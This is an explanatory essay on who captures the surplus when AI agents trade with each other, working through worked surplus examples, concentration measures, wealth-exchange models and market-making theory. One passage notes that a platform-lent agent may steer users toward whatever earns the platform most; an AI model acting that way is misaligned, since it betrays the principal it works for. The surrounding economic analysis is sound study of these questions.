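# Who captures the gains when AI agents trade with one another at scale

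## What agents trade and how gains are measured

An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf. In a market, it searches for offers, bargains over terms, places orders or makes payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to follow written instructions, and use tools to browse websites, send messages and move money. Such agents already trade with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees made 186 deals over the employees' belongings without human help. Mastercard now has a service that lets agents pay one another, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

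In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of agents in digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make markets more efficient by cutting the cost of searching and negotiating. They add that this efficiency does not determine who receives the resulting income.

### Agents, principals and operators

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When a consumer sends an assistant to find a flight and an airline's service agent answers, the consumer and the airline are both principals. The operator is the firm or person that runs agents and keeps their trading profit or fees. A trading firm that runs agents with its own money is both principal and operator. When someone shops through an assistant on a phone, the shopper is only a principal, and the company behind the assistant is the operator.

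An operator's interests can differ from the principal's. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user takes from site to site, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent has better access to the platform's data and takes the user little effort to set up, but it may steer the user toward whatever earns the platform the most.

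The number of agents is a very poor measure of how many parties share the gains, because one person can run many agents. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, advertised 1.5 million of them. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind those agents, an average of 88 agents each. Ownership may also be very uneven. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, wrote that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. If those accounts were among the 1.5 million, he held a third of the total.

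The same arithmetic applies to markets, although Moltbook is not one. If one operator ran 10,000 trading agents that each earned a dollar, a list of agents would show 10,000 small, equal earners. The operator is therefore the right unit for measuring concentration where records allow it, but often they do not. Hadfield and Koh (2025) noted in *An Economy of AI Agents* that no system yet existed for registering agents and tying each one to a legally accountable person.

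### One trade and its division

Suppose a dataset is worth $100 to a buyer and would cost the seller $60 to assemble and deliver. Trading it creates $100 − $60 = $40 of value, called the surplus or the gains from trade. The surplus for a whole market is the sum of these differences over all the trades that take place.

The price determines how the surplus is divided but does not change its total. At any price p between $60 and $100, the buyer gains 100 − p dollars and the seller gains p − 60, which add up to $40. A price of $80 gives each side $20, while a price of $95 gives the buyer $5 and the seller $35. A party's capture is the share of the surplus it keeps, so the seller's capture at $95 is 87.5%.

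If the two agents trade at $80 on a platform that charges the seller $5, and the buyer pays $3 for the language model used to search and bargain, the $40 gain is divided as follows.

| Party | Calculation | Holds | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 100 − 80 − 3 | $17 | 42.5% |
| Seller | 80 − 60 − 5 | $15 | 37.5% |
| Platform | fee | $5 | 12.5% |
| Model supplier | bill | $3 | 7.5% |

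Who pays each charge matters less when the buyer and the seller can adjust the price. After the two charges, $32 remains for them to share. If they bargain as equals, they will settle on a price of $81, which leaves each of them with $16. At that price, the seller has passed part of the platform's fee on to the buyer.

The last two rows of the table, though, show receipts before costs. If the model used $2 worth of electricity and processor time, then $2 of the $40 was spent on carrying out the trade, and the supplier gained only $1. The platform also has to run servers and check for fraud. Suppose it would stay in business for $2 a trade, including an ordinary return to its owners. The remaining $3 it receives is rent, meaning income above what a party needs to keep supplying its service. Most of the argument over who captures the gains is about rent, since few people object to a platform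 covering its costs. Rent is also the hardest quantity to observe, because outsiders rarely know what a firm would have accepted.

How the gains are divided can also change their total. A second buyer who values the dataset at $66 could trade with the seller for a joint gain of $6, but the $8 of charges exceeds that gain, so the trade does not happen and the $6 is lost. Hadfield and Koh explain that gains can also be lost when principals instruct their agents to be in no hurry to settle. This helps against an eager opponent, but if both principals do it, the agents may waste much of the surplus or fail to agree at all.

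### The claimants

A fuller list of claimants includes the two principals, the operators of their agents, the suppliers of models and computing power, the platform where the parties meet, the payment service that moves the money and, in some markets, a market maker. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell at quoted prices and earns the difference between them, called the spread. One company may fill several of these roles. For example, a platform that lends its visitors an agent running on the platform's own model can collect as the platform, the agent's operator and the model supplier.

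It is unclear how much operators and model suppliers will be able to charge. Human agents often take a percentage of the deal, and Shahidi and colleagues attribute the high fees in adversarial negotiations partly to the scarcity of the best people. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so that scarcity should mostly disappear. But the same researchers suggest that if an agent bargains better when it uses more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. Operators might also give agents away and earn money from advertising, in which case the principal gets no bill and the operator's income is included in the price of the goods.

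Platforms currently collect referral fees for bringing buyers and sellers together. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) argue that agents able to deal directly with one another would weaken platforms' ability to charge these fees, because the people and businesses using the agents could switch platforms easily. They also describe the opposite outcome, in which a few large firms run closed networks, decide which agents may talk to which, and make substantial profits from that control.

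There is no natural division to fall back on when several parties are all necessary. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use a person's account on a platform, makes this easy to see. *Delegation Rights* has a user, an agent provider and a platform who each invest an amount (call these x, y and z), and the gross surplus is

V = B·xᵃ·yᵇ·zᶜ

where B is a positive constant and the exponents are positive and add up to less than 1. If any of the three invests nothing, V is zero, so each can say with equal justice that the whole surplus depends on it. Nor does it help to pay each party at the rate its last unit of investment adds to the surplus. Those payments come to aV, bV and cV. With exponents of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 they would use up 80% of the surplus and leave 20% to bargain over. The model also subtracts a cost for privacy leaks, fraud and system load, some of which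 falls on third parties who have no claim on the surplus at all.

### Four markets

In markets for services, agents hire others to do work. Walmart, for example, uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). The worker may be another agent, as in *Diagon* (2026), an experimental market where agents post tasks from their principals and other agents submit sealed bids to do them.

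In data markets, agents pay to read or copy information, from a single web page to a large dataset. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, lets site owners charge agents for each visit. Once the data exist, another copy costs the seller almost nothing, so both sides can gain at a wide range of prices.

In markets for compute, agents buy processor time or a better place in the queue for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which agents would bid for both. Nobody can store processor time for later, so its value depends heavily on when it is available.

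In financial markets, agents trade shares, currencies or crypto tokens, as simpler programs have done for years. Buyers generally want an asset for the income it will pay or the price it will sell for later, so the surplus comes from moving risk to those who mind it less, or from letting someone raise cash when they need it.

Financial assets need particular care because a trader can make a large profit from a trade that creates little or no surplus. If news makes a $10 share worth $11, and a fast agent buys it at $10 before the seller reacts, the agent earns $1 and the seller loses $1. The trade creates no surplus unless the two also differ in their need for cash or tolerance of risk.

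### Why gains might concentrate, and why they might not

Speed might concentrate gains because the first agent to reach a bargain takes all of it, even if the next arrives only a thousandth of a second later. Reusing capital might also concentrate gains because an operator that trades the same $1,000 a hundred times a day collects a hundred small margins while a slower rival collects one. Market making might have the same effect because whoever handles the most orders can match purchases against sales with the least risk, quote the narrowest spread and so attract still more orders. Competition might undo all this if rivals see the profits, copy the software, buy the same speed and undercut the spread until it covers only the cost of the service.

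Existing writing on agents gives reasons to expect that gains could be concentrated or widely shared. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading on stock exchanges, and worry that people with better models, more computing power and better information would gain slightly more in each of a great many negotiations. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm whose agents improve with the data they generate may have falling costs, which would favour large firms. But they also expect agents to search more cheaply than people do, which should increase competition among sellers, and they caution that a large firm need not have market power. These are arguments about what could happen, and the outcome depends largely on whether the advantage is something a rival can buy, like a faster connection, or something that grows with use, like a store of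 private data.

### Measures of concentration

In a market where five operators earn $50, $20, $15, $10 and $5, total earnings are $100. The simplest measure is the top-firm share, which is 50% here.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, here 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250. It ranges from near zero, when there are many small firms, to 10,000, when there is only one. American competition agencies generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). The agencies use those thresholds to judge mergers, so they are at best a rough guide for shares of trading profit.

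The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone earns the same to nearly 1 when one party earns everything. It equals the average gap between two operators' earnings divided by twice the mean earnings. The average gap counts every pair in both orders and each operator once against itself. The ten gaps in this market add up to $200, so the average gap is 2 × 200 / 25 = $16. Mean earnings are $20, so the Gini coefficient is 16 / 40 = 0.40.

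| Who earns the $100 | Gini | Herfindahl | Top-firm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five operators | 0.40 | 3,250 | 50% |
| The same operators, counted as 100 agents earning $1 each | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| The same operators, plus five more that earn nothing | 0.70 | 3,250 | 50% |
| Two operators earning $50 each | 0 | 5,000 | 50% |

The second row illustrates the Moltbook problem. The third shows how much the Gini coefficient depends on who is included, since adding five idle accounts raises it from 0.40 to 0.70 without changing anyone's income. In the fourth, two firms share a market equally, yet the Herfindahl index is the highest in the table. A Gini coefficient from one study therefore can't be compared with a Herfindahl index from another. Neither measures rent, because two equal firms might compete so hard that they barely cover their costs.

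Measured concentration also depends on what is being divided. *Diagon* reports one Gini coefficient for agents' final balances and another for the number of contracts they complete, and the two can differ if busy agents earn little on each contract. Trading profit is harder to divide into shares because it can be negative. If one operator makes $150 and the others together lose $50, the winner's share of the $100 total is 150%, so researchers have to use shares of trading volume or of the winners' profits alone.

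### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The simplest exchange models hold total wealth fixed and let it pass back and forth between traders. Because only the division of wealth can change, these models can show whether repeated trade is enough to concentrate wealth, but not whether trade creates value.

In market theory, researchers specify the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, so they can calculate the total gain and each party's share exactly, as long as the assumptions hold. The conclusions can be sensitive to those assumptions. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) tracks consumer surplus and platform profit separately when shoppers use AI, and finds that who gains depends on which products the platform carries. With one assortment, an AI assistant always raises total consumer surplus and lowers the platform's profit, while with another it can do the opposite.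 The platform and consumers as a group can also both gain while some individual consumers lose, which a single figure for consumer surplus would not show.

Exchange trading records that identify the traders show who made money from whom, often to the cent. They do not give the reasons for trading, so the surplus stays unknown. Changes in market rules are better evidence of cause. If an exchange removes the advantage of speed and spreads narrow, investors have probably been paying for that speed. The effect on total surplus is harder to measure, and researchers usually have to infer it from trading costs and volume. Blockchains, which are shared ledgers of transactions, make similar records public, but they list addresses rather than people, and one operator can hold thousands of addresses.

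Of the empirical sources here, only experiments with language-model agents can directly measure both the total surplus and how it is divided, because the experimenter assigns the values and costs. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents over supply contracts. The agents secured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before accounting for the cost of delay. When the same company's models bargained on both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Prices alone would not have been enough to separate the size of the surplus from its division. The weakness of the experiment is that the values were numbers in a prompt, and nobody stood to lose real money.

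Records of agent payments, by contrast, involve real money but contain only an amount, a date and a recipient. The record of the dataset trade would show the same $80 payment if the buyer had valued the data at $1,000. If a platform publishes its fees, an analyst can at least estimate its revenue, but not how much of that revenue is rent.

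## Simple exchange models: when repeated trade concentrates wealth

Physicists built most of the fixed-wealth exchange models, by analogy with a gas whose molecules exchange energy at random when they collide. Unless the researcher adds an advantage, no trader is cleverer, faster or better informed than another, so any concentration of wealth comes from luck and the rules of exchange.

### The yard-sale model

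Chakraborti, in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (2002), proposed what was later called the yard-sale model. Two traders meet at random, each puts in as much money as the poorer one has, and they split the pot at random. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, analyse a simpler version, in which a fair coin decides who wins a fixed fraction f of the poorer trader's wealth. They interpret the transfer as a pricing mistake. If two traders swap goods of equal value, neither gets richer, but if one overpays, the other gains the difference.

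The bet is fair in dollars. With f = 0.2, a trader with $100 who meets someone richer ends up with either $120 or $80, which averages $100. But wins and losses compound as percentages. A win followed by a loss leaves 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = $96, and so does a loss followed by a win. The average change in the logarithm of the trader's wealth is

½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f) = ½ ln(1 − f²)

At f = 0.2 this is −0.0204, a typical loss of about 2% a trade. After 50 wins and 50 losses, a trader who started with $100 has $100 × 0.96⁵⁰, or about $13.

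The average over all such traders is still $100, because a few of them win much more often than they lose. A trader who always meets richer partners has to win at least 56 of the 100 trades to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. A richer partner with $10,000 who bets $20 against a trader with $100 risks only 0.2% of their wealth, for which the formula gives a typical loss of only 0.02% over 100 trades.

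*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) makes the same point with two traders who own everything between them. If the stake were constant, their wealth would follow an ordinary random walk. In the yard-sale model, the steps shrink as either trader approaches zero. A trader who is nearly broke can win only tiny amounts, so recovery takes a long run of luck.

Chakraborti simulated 1,000 traders with an average of one unit of money each. After 15 million trades, more than 99% of them had nothing. That version is harsher than the coin toss because it puts the poorer trader's entire wealth at risk, and the typical loss is about 26% a trade. But the coin toss also concentrates wealth. Boghosian and colleagues cite a proof that the Gini coefficient in their version never falls and approaches 1 as one trader comes to hold everything. A high Gini coefficient in an experimental market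 of language-model agents is therefore not enough to show that some agents trade better than others.

This result depends on the staking rule. Chakraborti also simulated pairs of traders who pool all their money and divide it at random. Their wealth settles into an exponential distribution, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Most traders have little, but nobody ends up with everything, because a trader who has lost it all can get a share of a partner's money in the next trade.

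### Speed and turnover

Agents can trade far more often than people. In the yard-sale model, the effect depends on whether stakes shrink as trades become more frequent. The following calculation is a deduction from the model, not a finding about any real market.

For small stakes, ½ ln(1 − f²) is close to −f²/2, so a trader who stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each of n trades a day typically loses a fraction of about nf²/2 daily. This loss grows in proportion to n if f stays fixed. But if the trader splits a fixed daily stake F evenly across the n trades, each trade risks F/n and the daily loss is about n(F/n)²/2 = F²/(2n), which is 1/n of the loss from staking F on a single trade.

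| Trades a day | Typical daily loss, staking 20% on every trade | Typical daily loss, splitting a 20% stake among the trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.02% |

The trader stakes a total of a fifth of their wealth each day throughout the last column, so turnover is the same, but the typical loss varies by a factor of 100. Reusing capital therefore does not concentrate wealth by itself, at least while the coin is fair, but it does when each reuse puts the same share of the capital at risk. The dividing line is a stake per trade that shrinks with the square root of the number of trades, which keeps the typical daily loss constant. If a trader makes 100 times as many trades and each is a tenth as large, the loss stays at about 2%.

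Splitting a large trade into small ones helps only if the small trades succeed or fail independently. An agent that misjudges a token's value and buys it in 100 pieces has still made one large bet, because the same error affects every purchase.

The owner's total capital also matters more than the balance of any one agent. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents with $100 each and tops up any that run low. If one agent loses $20, its balance falls by 20%, but the operator's total capital falls by only 0.2%. The operator can therefore survive a run of losses that would ruin someone with a single $100 agent.

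The model does not include reaction speed, because the coin is fair no matter who arrives first. A faster connection could affect the outcome only by increasing the number of trades or biasing the coin.

### Redistribution and an advantage for the richer trader

Boghosian and colleagues add one mechanism that counteracts concentration and another that strengthens it. In the first, every trader pays a fraction τ of their wealth per unit of time into a common pool that all traders share equally. A trader with wealth w therefore receives a net τ(w̄ − w), where w̄ is the average wealth, so traders below the average gain and those above it lose. The second mechanism tilts the coin toward the richer trader by an amount that grows with the gap between the two traders' wealth. The strength of this tilt, ζ, is also a rate per unit of time. An operator that spent past profits on better models or data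 might gain this kind of advantage.

The outcome depends on which rate is larger. If ζ is no greater than τ, no single trader ends up with a finite share of all wealth, meaning a share that stays above zero no matter how many traders there are. If ζ is greater than τ, one holder eventually has a share of

1 − τ/ζ

If redistribution is 2% a day and the advantage is 3%, for example, the richest holder ends up with a third of all wealth. Boghosian and colleagues checked the formula with simulations of 64 to 512 traders, and the results came closer to the formula as the number of traders grew.

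Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, also derived a simple equation for how the top holder's share c changes over time. The share changes at the rate c[ζ(1 − c) − τ], so it follows an S-shaped curve. With ζ at 3% and τ at 2%, as before, a small share initially grows by about 1% a day and doubles in roughly 70 days.

Faster trading can upset this balance because redistribution usually keeps to the calendar. Taxes fall due once a year, wages arrive once a month, and a principal might refill an agent's budget once a week. When the coin is fair, the long-run Gini coefficient depends only on the amount of redistribution per transaction. Boghosian and colleagues express this as τ/γ, where γ is the pace of trade, equal to nf² in the notation used above. Their numerical results closely fit

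G ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.37 (τ/γ)^0.594)

If traders stake 20% once a day and redistribution is 4% a day, so that τ/γ = 1, the Gini coefficient is about 0.30. With the same stake per trade, it rises to 0.62 at ten trades a day and 0.87 at 100. If traders instead split the daily 20% stake into ten equal trades, the coefficient falls to about 0.10. These figures are rough because the theory assumes very small stakes.

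Splitting a stake into smaller trades gives no such protection when the coin favours the richer trader. For a given tilt, ζ is proportional to turnover, the number of trades multiplied by the stake. Suppose ζ is 1% a day when everyone trades once a day, and redistribution is 2% a day. Five full-sized trades a day raise ζ to 5%, and the richest holder's eventual share rises from zero to 60%. Splitting one day's stake into five trades leaves ζ at 1%. The size of each stake determines how fast wealth concentrates when the coin is fair, but turnover also matters when the coin favours the richer trader.

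The threshold relies on the strong assumption that the richer trader's advantage keeps growing as the wealth gap widens. Suppose instead that this trader never wins more than 60% of the time, and makes five trades a day at a 20% stake against partners of average wealth. Its expected gain is 5 × 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2 times the average wealth each day. Redistribution of 2% a day cancels that gain once the trader has about 11 times the average, which is only about 1% of all wealth in a market of 1,000 traders. To become much richer, it would have to trade far more often than everyone else, for example by running thousands of agents.

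### When more exchange makes wealth more equal

Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (2000), came to almost the opposite conclusion about exchange. In the simplest form of their model, each person's wealth W changes according to

dW/dt = ηW + J(W̄ − W)

The random term η is the return on investments such as shares and housing, and σ² measures how widely those returns vary. J is the rate at which people spend their wealth on one another's products, and W̄ is average wealth. Everyone spends in proportion to their wealth and receives an equal part of what everyone else spends, so people richer than average spend more than they receive.

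In the long run, the fraction of people with more than W falls off as 1/W^μ among the very rich, where

μ = 1 + J/σ²

A higher μ means fewer great fortunes. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest values of about 10% for σ and 1% a year for J, which give μ = 2. People with more than a given large fortune then outnumber those with more than ten times that amount by 100 to 1. Doubling J raises μ to 3 and the ratio to 1,000 to 1.

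The two models give different results because the risk comes from different sources. In the yard-sale model, every exchange is a bet, so more exchange means more risk. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, exchange carries no risk, and all the luck comes from investment returns. Their exchange term, J(W̄ − W), has the same form as the redistribution term in the yard-sale model, τ(w̄ − w), so increasing J is mathematically the same as redistributing faster.

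Trade between agents includes both kinds of exchange. An agent that pays a posted price for a web page or an hour of processor time is spending much as people do in Bouchaud and Mézard's model. When it buys a token that may be overpriced, it is making something closer to a yard-sale bet. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, only the ratio J/σ² affects the long-run distribution, so if agents sped up spending and speculation equally, wealth would reach the same distribution sooner. If they sped up speculation alone, wealth would become less equal.

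The equalising effect also requires spending to spread widely. When everyone trades with everyone at the same rate, no individual ends up with a finite share of total wealth, as *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) restates. But when Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a random network in which people had four trading partners on average, a few individuals did hold a finite share once J/σ² fell below about 0.3. *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) uses a different sign of concentration, the point at which the variance of wealth becomes infinite. It also finds that concentration persists on a random network at rates of exchange that would prevent it if everyone traded with everyone.

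Sparse networks have a different effect in yard-sale models. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) describes a result by Börgers and Greengard, who found that in many such networks wealth collects with local winners, no two of whom are neighbours, rather than with a single trader. Limiting who can trade with whom limits whom a winner can bet against, whereas in Bouchaud and Mézard's model it limits how widely a rich person's spending spreads.

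Bouchaud and Mézard also consider lopsided spending, in which some people regularly receive more from their partners than they pay back. Wealth can then accumulate with those people even without speculation. If agents bought mostly from a few platforms or model suppliers, faster spending would concentrate money in those firms instead of evening it out.

### Random traders who never take a loss

All of these models move wealth between traders without measuring the gains from trade. Gode and Sunder (1993) measured those gains in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, using a market of programs that submitted random bids and offers. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the experiment grew out of a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University, where students who had written programs to trade with one another asked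 their teacher for a program to compete against.

Sunder and Gode's program needed a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the item's value to that buyer. The program had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise profit. Its only restriction was that it could not propose a price at which it would lose money. Twelve copies, six buying and six selling, traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

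Prices settled close to the $82 to $86 range that economic theory predicted. The programs realised about 99% of the possible surplus, almost the same as the students had achieved by hand in the same market. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

The explanation lies mostly in the market's rules. The main danger is that a low-value buyer gets the good ahead of a high-value one. No buyer bids above its own value, so low-value buyers tend to bid less, and the auction fills the highest bid first. Sunder considers a difficult case for random traders, with one unit worth trading and many less suitable buyers. Allocating the unit at random could waste nearly all the surplus. Binding bids and priority for the highest one guarantee an expected 75% of the surplus, and letting sellers name prices as well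 raises this to 81%.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes that market structure largely determines market outcomes and will matter even more when the traders are software with opaque strategies. That conclusion applies to the size of the surplus, but Sunder points out that efficiency does not measure how the surplus is distributed.

LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, measured how the surplus was divided as well as its total. They repeated the experiment with 200 random traders, each able to buy or sell one unit. They calculated each trader's competitive share, the profit they would have made if everyone had traded at the price that balances supply and demand. The market realised 91% of the possible surplus, but the traders received only 71% of their competitive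 shares. The other 20 points went to traders who got better than the competitive price or who would not have traded at that price.

LiCalzi and colleagues also found that the 1993 result depended on a rule that had received little attention. After every trade, the market cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, and the traders then submitted new ones. Without this rule, efficiency fell to about 50%. Cancelling less often could improve the division of the surplus while reducing the total only slightly. In a market of 1,000 traders, cancelling after a fifth of trades instead of all raised the competitive shares received from 74% to 79%, while efficiency stayed above 93%. A detail of market design can therefore shift several percent of the surplus between traders who have no strategy.

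The rule against losses also prevents the mistake that concentrates wealth in the yard-sale model. A buyer who never pays more than an item is worth to them may get a poor deal but won't end up worse off. A principal can give an agent this rule for a purchase whose value is known in advance. The rule can fail for a financial asset that the agent intends to resell, because its value depends on a future price, and a limit based on a wrong forecast still allows a loss.

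### Production, consent and mutual gain

In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), Gallegati, Keen and two other economists sympathetic to this line of research objected that physicists working on economic questions often ignored existing economics and used weak statistics. They were particularly concerned about exchange models that keep the total amount of money fixed, as energy is conserved in a gas. Such models cannot represent production or the fact that trade usually leaves both sides better off.

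In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley agreed that money is not conserved, because banks create and destroy it through credit. But he rejected the proposed remedy of borrowing economists' models of production, which in his view had no adequate empirical basis either. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, Ormerod (2016), one of the original critics, credited the field with important additions to knowledge but found that unfamiliarity with economics and poor statistics were still holding it back.

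Others defend the fixed total for a narrower purpose. In *Development of Econophysics* (2021), the physicist Bikas K. Chakrabarti argues that a pure trading market has no production and that its traders can neither print nor destroy money. This is a reasonable approximation for an afternoon of trading in shares or tokens, unless traders borrow. It fits markets in services poorly, because buyers there usually want something done. Boghosian and colleagues accept that the yard-sale model must include production and consumption before anyone uses it to guide policy.

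The traders in the yard-sale model also never refuse a trade. Someone who knew that a 20% bet typically shrinks their wealth by 2% would have good reason to decline it, and a principal could instruct an agent to decline such bets. People do take them, often because they believe the odds favour them. Researchers have since added risk aversion, rational behaviour and production to versions of the model, according to *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks*.

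A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how much mutual gain it takes to offset the typical loss. Suppose every trade also gives the poorer trader a certain benefit worth a fraction g of their wealth. Their typical wealth holds steady when

(1 + g)² − f² = 1

At a stake of 20%, g has to be just under 2%, about a tenth of the amount staked. At a stake of 2%, it has to be only 0.02%, or a hundredth of the amount staked. Most everyday purchases meet this condition easily, since they are small compared with the buyer's wealth and worth noticeably more to the buyer than the price. Speculative trades often do not, because much of one side's gain comes from the other side's loss. A trader whose wealth holds steady can still fall behind if the richer partner keeps most of the surplus from every trade.

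## Market theory: how speed, capital reuse and quoting prices earn money

In the yard-sale model, traders have no reason to trade and get no reward for arriving first. Economists who study trading rules in detail have models that include both, so they can calculate who pays for a market maker's quotes or a fast trader's speed.

### Quoting prices

A market maker offers to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a higher price, the ask. Quoting both is useful because buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. But the market maker risks trading with people who know more than it does. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early account of the business, according to which a market maker survives only if it gains more from people who need to trade than it loses to people who trade on information.

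Glosten and Milgrom (1985) turned this idea into a model in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and 20% of traders know which. These informed traders buy if it is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90. The other 80% trade for other reasons, such as a need for cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker cannot tell which traders are informed.

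If it quoted $100 both ways, it would break even with the uninformed traders and lose $10 to every informed one. It therefore needs an ask, A, above $100. The next trader is an informed buyer with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which costs the market maker 110 − A. With probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the next trader is an uninformed buyer, who brings in A − 100 on average. The market maker breaks even when

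0.1 × (110 − A) = 0.4 × (A − 100)

which gives A = $102. The same calculation for sellers gives a bid of $98.

Competition pushes the quotes to these levels. If one market maker asked $103, another could ask $102.50, win every buyer and still make a profit. Nobody would ask less than $102, because selling below that price would lose money on average.

In 100 such trades, each in a new asset so that earlier trades don't affect the quotes, the market maker gains an average of $2 from each of the 80 uninformed traders and loses $8 to each of the 20 informed ones. Its gains and losses both total $160, so it makes no profit. If each uninformed trader would give up as much as $3 to trade now instead of waiting, their trades create a surplus of $240, of which they keep $80 and the informed traders take $160. This calculation leaves out a benefit of the informed traders' orders, which make later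 prices more accurate.

A monopolist could quote $97 and $103 instead. The uninformed traders would pay their whole $240, of which the informed traders would receive $140 and the market maker would keep $100 as rent. But a $6 spread doesn't prove that a market maker is earning rent, because the competitive half-spread in this example is $10 multiplied by the informed share of traders. If 30% of traders were informed, a market maker would need the same $6 spread to break even.

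Glosten and Milgrom suggest a way to distinguish the two cases in trading records. When the spread comes only from adverse selection, a purchase raises the chance that the asset is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, and its expected value from $100 to $102, so on average the price stays there. When part of the spread covers costs or profit, the price tends to fall back after a purchase, because the ask is higher than the expected value even after the purchase is taken into account.

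The spread narrows as trades reveal information. After one purchase, the market maker moves its quotes to $100 and about $103.85. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the quotes are about $106.70 and $108.40.

Informed traders can earn more in total when there are fewer of them. If 10% of traders are informed instead of 20%, the opening spread is half as wide, but prices take about four times as many trades to absorb the information. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that the average spread over the whole period is then about twice as wide, so the smaller group takes roughly twice as much. An agent with data that nobody else holds can profit for much longer than one of many agents with the same data.

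Real market makers have other costs. If handling each trade costs 50 cents, the quotes move to $97.50 and $102.50, and the extra 50 cents pays for the service of handling the trade. Fixed costs favour large operators, who can spread them over more trades. According to Glosten and Milgrom, a hundredfold increase in volume would cut the part of the spread that covers fixed costs to a hundredth of its size, while the part that covers adverse selection might fall only to a tenth.

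Adverse selection can also destroy the surplus. The uninformed traders in the example will pay no more than $3, so once more than 30% of traders are informed, no spread can both keep the uninformed traders and cover the market maker's losses, and the market closes. It may stay closed, because the trading that would reveal information has stopped. Glosten and Milgrom note that some monopoly power could leave everyone better off, because a market maker sure of later profits could keep the market open at a loss while the information gap was widest. Some of what looks like rent on later trades would then make up for those early losses.

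### Being first

Informed traders profit from something that others do not know. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) showed that fast traders can profit even from news that everyone receives at the same moment. When S&P 500 futures move, every trading firm knows that funds tracking the same index are briefly mispriced. A firm quoting the old price for such a fund rushes to cancel its quote, while its rivals rush to trade against it, which the paper calls sniping. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, a rival's order can be filled before the cancellation is processed.

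In their model, investors arrive at random, and each needs to buy or sell one share. The share's value is public and occasionally jumps. N equally fast trading firms can either quote prices or snipe. Suppose that each minute ten investors arrive and the value jumps once, by 11 cents. Let h be the half-spread, the distance in cents from the share's value to either quote.

A firm that quotes earns 10h cents a minute from investors. When the value jumps, its old quote is wrong by 11 − h cents. It is one of N firms in the race, so it cancels too late with probability (N − 1)/N. A sniper wins with probability 1/N. Since any firm can do either job, both must be equally profitable:

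10h − (N − 1)/N × (11 − h) = 1/N × (11 − h)

The terms in N combine, leaving 10h = 11 − h, so the half-spread is 1 cent. The general condition, when every jump is the same size, is

investor arrivals × half-spread = jump arrivals × (jump size − half-spread)

Each side equals 10 cents a minute, which is what investors pay and trading firms compete for. With five firms, the one that quotes collects 10 cents, expects to lose 8 to snipers, and keeps 2. The other four firms are the snipers, and they also expect to earn 2 cents each.

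More firms would split the same total profit into smaller shares, because the condition does not depend on N, the number of firms. Undercutting protects investors in Glosten and Milgrom's model, but here it stops while firms still earn a profit. A firm that cut its half-spread to 0.9 cents would make only about 0.9 cents a minute, less than the 2 cents it could make by sniping someone else's quote.

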